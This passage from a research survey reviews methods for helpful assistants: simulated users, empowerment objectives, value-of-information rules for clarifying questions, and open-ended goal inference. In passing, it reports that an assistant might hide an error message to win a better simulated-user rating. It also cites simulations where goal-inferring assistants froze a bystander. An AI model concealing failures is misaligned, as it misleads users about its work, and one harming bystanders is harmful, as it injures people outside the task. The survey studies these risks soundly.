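Naous and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter simulator to train a small assistant, and measured how many items on WildBench's checklists its answers satisfied:

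| Simulator | Source of reward | Items satisfied | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-play | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-play | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Trained on real users, no private evaluations | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Trained on real users, with private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
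| Trained on real users, with private evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Using the simulator's own ratings reduced the computation by more than half without making the assistant worse. The trained assistants differed little in quality, given that repeated tests of the same assistant varied by up to about a point. All the simulators in this experiment started from a real user's first message, which may have reduced the advantage of the realistic ones. No people tested the assistants.

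This saving has a disadvantage. The simulated user knows the intent, but Naous and colleagues deliberately limit its thoughts to things a real user could notice. That makes its behaviour more realistic, but it also makes the reward depend on the user's impression of the work instead of on the work itself. An assistant that hides an error message, as in the installation example by Lang and colleagues, might earn a better rating, whereas a judge that could see the failure would penalise it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, similarly warns that optimising an assistant for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently encourage behaviour that weakens people's control over their lives in the long term. A developer could use the simulator's messages for practice but take the final score from hidden tests or a better-informed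 judge.

### Helping without inferring the goal

A rival approach trains an assistant to leave people able to achieve many different things, without working out which one they want. Its objective is *empowerment*, how much a person's actions influence what happens next. The usual measure is *mutual information*, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result.

Suppose a person steps in one of four directions, each equally often. If all four directions are clear, each step leads to a different place, and the mutual information between the step and the place reached is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, the person stays put half the time, and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would clear the boxes without asking where the person wants to go.

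The original definition takes the maximum over every way the person could act, which is hard to compute in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a more practical method based on how the person actually behaves. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the person's latest action makes the future easier to predict.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. If the next few lines are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

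The Empower method learns from finished programs and needs no feedback from users. It starts at a random point in a program and finds the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. The assistant then learns to suggest that continuation. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.84, but the fourth would lower it to 0.42, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

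In simulations, a language model played the programmer and accepted or rejected each suggestion. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests with this assistant and with the best of the others built on the same model. The others were either untrained or trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

| Assistant's base model | Gemma 3 as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama 3.3 as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
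|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every case, but its lead varied greatly with the model that simulated the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use Empower than an untrained assistant limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants may therefore have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. The study also used a threshold of about 0.06, much lower than in the simulations, and covered only two short programming exercises.

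Stopping at unpredictable text only roughly maximises empowerment. A variable's name may be hard to predict but matter little to the programmer, and the assistant would still stop there. The method also doesn't help with decisions that depend on what a particular user wants. In the letter example, such an assistant could correct obvious spelling mistakes and leave the rest to the user. That is a safe way to begin, but a user who wants a rewrite has to write it or ask for it.

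More influence is not always better for the user either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard measure of empowerment for leaving out people's limited rationality and whether they reach their goals. Someone who can't keep track of 50 options may gain nothing from having them. The paper also points out that the measure includes no way to combine the empowerment of several people, and proposes an objective that combines their power fairly.

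Helping one person can reduce another's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in small simulated rooms with boxes and walls. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The researchers counted how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

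| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses influence: empowerment | Bystander loses influence: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both objectives ignored the bystander, but the assistants that inferred goals did more harm once they had more power. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze them to stop it. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing them offered less benefit. In other rooms, the assistant harmed the bystander by not freeing them when they were trapped behind a box in a corner where the user's goal never appeared.

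Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In rooms where the original objective had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's influence 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise, but the user earned less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and they know of no objective way to decide whose influence should count for more.

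## Deciding during a conversation whether to ask

Training against simulated users can teach an assistant when to ask questions. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have it calculate, before each reply, whether a question is worth asking. For example, a user might ask, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant can name one actor or first ask which film the user means.

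### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain in reward from learning something before acting. For a question q and a belief b, it is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b)·V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under belief b. The sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after hearing y.

Suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.7 and the remake 0.3. Naming the right actor earns 1 point and naming the wrong one earns 0, so answering at once with the actor from the 1947 film earns 0.7 points on average. If the assistant asks and the user says which film they mean, it always earns 1 point, an average gain of 0.3. The assistant should therefore ask if the penalty for interrupting the user with a question is less than 0.3 points.

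An answer has value only if it might change what the assistant does. Suppose users sometimes misremember which version they saw and are right 80% of the time. Following their answer then earns 0.8 points, so the question is worth 0.1. If they are right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant does just as well by always naming Gwenn.

The question also has no value if one reply suits both intents, such as a reply that names both actors. Asking would still remove all the assistant's uncertainty about the film (0.88 bits of entropy), but the user would be no better off. An assistant that asks questions to reduce uncertainty would therefore ask this one needlessly.

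Suppose the user can correct a wrong answer by saying "no, the remake", which loses c points. Answering first is then worth 0.7 + 0.3(1 − c), or 1 − 0.3c, so asking first is better only when the question loses less than 0.3c points. If c is 0.2, that limit is 0.06. This assumes that users notice every mistake. If they notice only half of them, answering first loses 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.18 points on average, so the limit rises to 0.18, three times as high.

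### How REVOIR decides

An assistant can't do this calculation exactly in open conversation, because nobody can list every intent or every reply. REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built for their conversational assistance game, uses a language model to produce a small sample of each. Its version for answering questions goes through these steps at every turn:

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes five things the user might mean. It can keep or drop intents from the previous turn.
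2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for consistency with what the user has said. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that add up to one.
3. It writes the answer it would give now and scores that answer against each intent. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
4. It proposes five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each of the five intents and writes that user's reply.
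5. After each imagined reply, it updates the weights, writes a new answer and scores it. The average result, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
6. If the best question is worth more than acting, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it answers.

Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 point at twice the limit.

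When the user can correct the answer, REVOIR adds a term to the value of acting:

(1 − largest weight) × (expected reward after a correction − its cost)

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this formula reproduces the calculation above. However, it estimates the chance of a correction from the assistant's doubt about the intent and ignores the quality of the answer. An answer that names both Santas needs no correction and earns 1 point, but the formula can value it at 1.3. This error does no harm here because answering is the right choice anyway, but it could make the assistant answer too soon when its reply is only fairly good for every intent.

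With five questions and five intents, REVOIR imagines 25 replies per turn. If it called the model separately for every step, each imagined reply would need 12 calls: one to write it, five to rescore the intents, one to write a new answer and five to score that answer. Another 13 calls for everything else would bring the total to 313 per turn. The reported token counts are far too low for this. At the tightest word limit, the small model Llama 3.1 8B used about 10,600 tokens per conversation and asked about two questions, which would leave about 11 tokens per call. The program must therefore combine many of these steps, unless the reported totals leave some of them out. Even by those totals, REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as *ReAct*, a standard method that prompts the model to write a line of reasoning and then choose an action.

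### Fewer questions on ambiguous queries

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous queries like the one about Santa. The language model GPT-4o-mini both played the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, the user could correct it. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. For methods with a word limit, it shows results at the tightest and loosest limits. The information-gain method is the same as REVOIR except that it rewards certainty about the intent instead of a good answer.

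| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, tight limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, loose limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
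| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

On this model, REVOIR's main advantage is bothering the user less. Its scores are close to ReAct's, and even a version of the assistant that had seen the correct answer scored only 0.619. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before, in line with the theory. With the loose limit, its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9, while the other methods' totals rose. With the tight limit, however, REVOIR's total rose slightly.

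The results were better on larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every form of ReAct when the answer was final. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked until they were certain enough came close to REVOIR's score but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Extra reasoning did not lead models to ask more questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", ReAct asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question. They tested only small reasoning models, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest ones.

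One model did well by covering several interpretations of a question in a single answer. Asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the story. With some reasoning switched on, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask a clarifying question. It helped that the scoring did not penalise length, but the strategy is also sensible when reading a few extra lines is easier than answering a question. It is less useful when the user has to act on a single result, such as a letter to a landlord that must be sent tonight.

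### Breakfast for a stranger

In ADAPT, the second test, a simulated household robot makes breakfast for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the breakfast satisfies. To estimate the value of acting in this test, REVOIR writes a plan, predicts the state of the kitchen afterwards and judges which preferences the breakfast would satisfy. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the rival methods could ask at any time.

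The researchers represented the robot's belief in two ways. One gives a weight to each of six complete profiles of what the person might like. The other gives a separate probability to each of 16 individual preferences, much as AssistanceZero predicts each block of a house separately. The table shows results for people who were new to the robot.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
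| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks at every opportunity | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples of other people's | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR needed no training and satisfied 56% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. For people already in the data, the best results were 58.8% for REVOIR and 44.1% for the fine-tuned model. The 58.8% is inflated because the examples in REVOIR's prompt included those people's own preferences.

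How REVOIR represented its belief about the person mattered more than its rule for asking. With complete profiles and no examples, it did no better than ReAct and asked about as many questions. Using separate preferences instead raised its score by about 15 points without more questions. Carefully calculating what to ask helps little if the calculation starts from six poor guesses about the person.

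The test was also rather favorable to REVOIR, because the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the user and the imagined user whose replies REVOIR forecasts, with almost the same instructions. On CondAmbigQA, by contrast, the simulated user and the assistant ran on different models.

### When the price of a question is known

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the same idea. Its assistant starts with a fixed list of possible intents and asks only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each intent, a language model estimates how likely each answer is. The assistant can then calculate each question's VoI directly as a sum, subtract a fixed penalty for asking, and ask the best question if the result is positive.

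This makes the assistant take the stakes into account. If it is 95% sure of its guess, an answer that removes all doubt raises its expected score by 0.05 points when a correct guess earns 1 point, and by 0.5 when a correct guess earns 10. Dong and colleagues tested both cases by having the assistant guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose an illness for 10. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

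The other tests were recommending flights and shopping online from requests with details removed. Across the four domains, the method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. Several of those rivals had settings that the researchers tuned for each task, while the new method needed no tuning. A further test with Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the price of a question in the guessing games:

| Price per question | Value of information | Best rival |
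|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the best alternative was an assistant that never asked. With accurate estimates, the value-of-information method would have done at least as well on average, because it would have asked only when a question's expected benefit exceeded the penalty. Its negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

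### Asking without calculating the reward

Other methods avoid estimating rewards. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a larger one. The larger model handles requests from a shop's or an airline's customers by calling software tools. After each call, the small model can put a question Q to the user and receive an answer A. Its reward is

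R = (1/L)·[log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where G is a written description of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens, and x is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier for the model to predict. Asking nothing earns exactly 0, and a distracting question can earn less than that. The simulated user in training gave away details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the model could have earned the reward by asking something vague.

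The trained questioner raised the share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, averaged over five larger models, and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained questioner more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. The trained questioner had practised only on shop requests, but it helped more with airline requests.

This training needs a record of each user's true goal, which developers rarely have for real conversations. The reward also counts every detail of the goal equally, whether or not it affects what the assistant should do. Better questions can only prevent failures caused by misunderstanding the user, and most failures of Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models, had other causes. It completed 15.4% of tasks from vague requests, 17.8% with the questioner's help, and still only 18% when the researchers gave it the user's full intent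 at the start.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a rule that takes much less computation and needs neither training nor simulated replies. Before each action, the model outputs its confidence that the action will help and its uncertainty about the request, where 0 means that the request is fully specified and 1 means that it leaves out critical details. If this uncertainty is at least 0.5, the assistant asks a clarifying question. The rule uses two numbers because a single confidence score can't distinguish a vague request from a clear but difficult one, and only the vague one calls for a question.

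Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. The assistants spotted incomplete requests better with the two numbers than with a single confidence score, but results varied greatly between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11%. Average success across all the benchmarks also fell slightly, from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0%. In the failed attempts that Matsnev examined, the assistant had often reasoned mostly about whether the request was complete and little about the task.

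Neither number measures whether the missing detail matters. The request about Santa is clearly incomplete, so an assistant following this rule would ask about it, even though naming both actors would be enough.

### Whether the model's probabilities are beliefs

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both prompt a language model to imagine an answer and then state its new belief. For the calculation to work, the average of these possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the assistant's present belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this equality to prove that free information never lowers the expected reward. Bayes' rule guarantees the equality, but a language model's stated beliefs need not satisfy it because nothing forces the model to follow Bayes' rule.

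If the assistant asks a question that has no bearing on which film the user means, its belief in the 1947 film should stay at 0.7 whatever the user says. But if the model becomes more confident after any exchange, and gives the film a probability of 0.9 whatever the answer, then answering afterwards seems worth 0.9 points, so the useless question seems to add 0.2. This kind of error would make the assistant ask too many questions, as in the test where asking did worse than not asking, though Dong and colleagues did not check for it.

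Overconfidence before the question has the opposite effect. If the model's stated confidence is 0.95 but it is right only 70% of the time, the calculated value of a perfect answer is 0.05 instead of 0.3, and the model will often fail to ask. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing illnesses, where mistakes would matter most.

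REVOIR's weights also don't reflect how common each intent is, because the model scores only how well an intent fits the conversation. An unusual meaning that contradicts nothing can therefore get as much weight as the obvious one. How much the evidence shifts the weights is also arbitrary. If one intent scores 10 and the other four score a neutral 5, the leading intent gets only a third of the weight. Using the model's own token probabilities would avoid an invented scale, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues decided against it because typos and message length can distort those probabilities.

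Training can help, as it did when Gemma 2 learned from an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations in the flight task. Asking for beliefs in an easier form may also help. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare two possible goals at a time. If it judges one more likely, that goal gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If it judges both likely, each gets one win point, and if it judges both unlikely, each gets one loss point. A goal's estimated strength is α/(α + β), where α is its total win points and β is its total loss points.

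In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, the model had to find the right answer among 20 candidates: four rewordings of each of five options. Pairwise comparison succeeded every time, while asking the model directly for a probability distribution succeeded in only 56% to 61% of cases. The test used factual questions, not conversations with users, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's stated probabilities may leave out information that pairwise comparison can recover.

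### When the true intent is not on the list

The advantage of pairwise comparison disappeared when the model had to generate the candidates itself. It then found the right answer a third of the time, no better than the other methods. Accurate weights can't make up for a list that omits the right answer, which is the same problem as giving it zero prior probability. The assistant also can't assign any value to a question whose useful answers it hasn't accounted for.

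This may have happened in ADAPT. Each question there lowered REVOIR's score by only 0.0005 points, so it should have kept asking until the expected gain from another question was almost zero. It stopped after two questions and satisfied 56% of preferences, while an assistant given all the preferences satisfied 65.5%. Either REVOIR underestimated the value of further questions, or the preferences it was missing were not among the 16 it had generated.

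Ma and colleagues allow for this in their *open-universe assistance game*, which replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" only when the assistant asks. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied.

Their method for playing this game, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), has a language model propose new goals after each round, remove those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. It passes the likely goals to another language model, which decides whether to act or keep talking. It also labels the unlikely ones so that the assistant can ask about them. GOOD therefore keeps a more flexible belief than REVOIR but does not calculate the value of asking a question. In tests on grocery shopping, household tasks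 and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, but used somewhat more computation. Ma and colleagues do not claim that GOOD is optimal.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that could detect when its list of goals was missing something. For each goal on the list, a language model played a user with that goal, and its token probabilities showed how likely such a user was to say what the real user had said. The list also included an "unspecified" goal, for which the model played a user with no particular aim. Suppose the other goals are cocoa and noodles, and the user says, "I'd like something refreshing." A user with no particular aim is more likely to say this than one who wants either, so the assistant looks for new goals. This method detects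 when none of the specific goals fits, but not when a wrong one fits fairly well.

### Looking only one question ahead

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues calculate a question's value as if the assistant had to act immediately after the answer. They repeat the calculation at every turn, so the assistant can still ask several questions in a row, but only if each looks worthwhile by itself.

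Suppose a user wants a letter rewritten to be either firm or friendly, and either short or detailed, with all four combinations equally likely. The right rewrite scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and a light edit scores 0.6 whatever the user wants. If the assistant learns only that the letter should be firm, its best guess at a rewrite has an expected score of 0.5, so it would still choose the light edit. Asking only about tone therefore doesn't raise the expected score, and neither does asking only about length. Asking both questions raises it from 0.6 to 1. If each question deducts 0.1 points, the assistant should ask both, but one that looks only one question ahead will ask neither.

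An assistant that can phrase its own questions, as REVOIR can, can avoid this problem by asking about tone and length in the same message. Methods limited to yes-or-no questions don't have this option. Planning two questions ahead would also solve the problem, but at REVOIR's settings the assistant would have to simulate 625 pairs of replies instead of 25 single replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave better estimates over several steps to future work.

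### Users who do not notice mistakes

None of these studies had real people answer the assistant's questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user less cooperative by having it sometimes brush questions aside with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user did not allow for such replies. When they made up one reply in five, REVOIR still scored highest when its answer was final. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its performance held up even when such replies were much more frequent, while ReAct's answers got worse.

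Nine people also read finished conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them, given what the user had meant. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. People would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. In six cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant.

Real users may well let such answers pass, particularly when they are asking because they don't know the facts. An assistant that relies on corrections would then treat the lack of one as success. In the example of the two films, asking first is worth three times as much when the user notices only half of all mistakes as when they notice them all. REVOIR estimates how often users will correct it from its own uncertainty alone, so it doesn't account for mistakes they miss.
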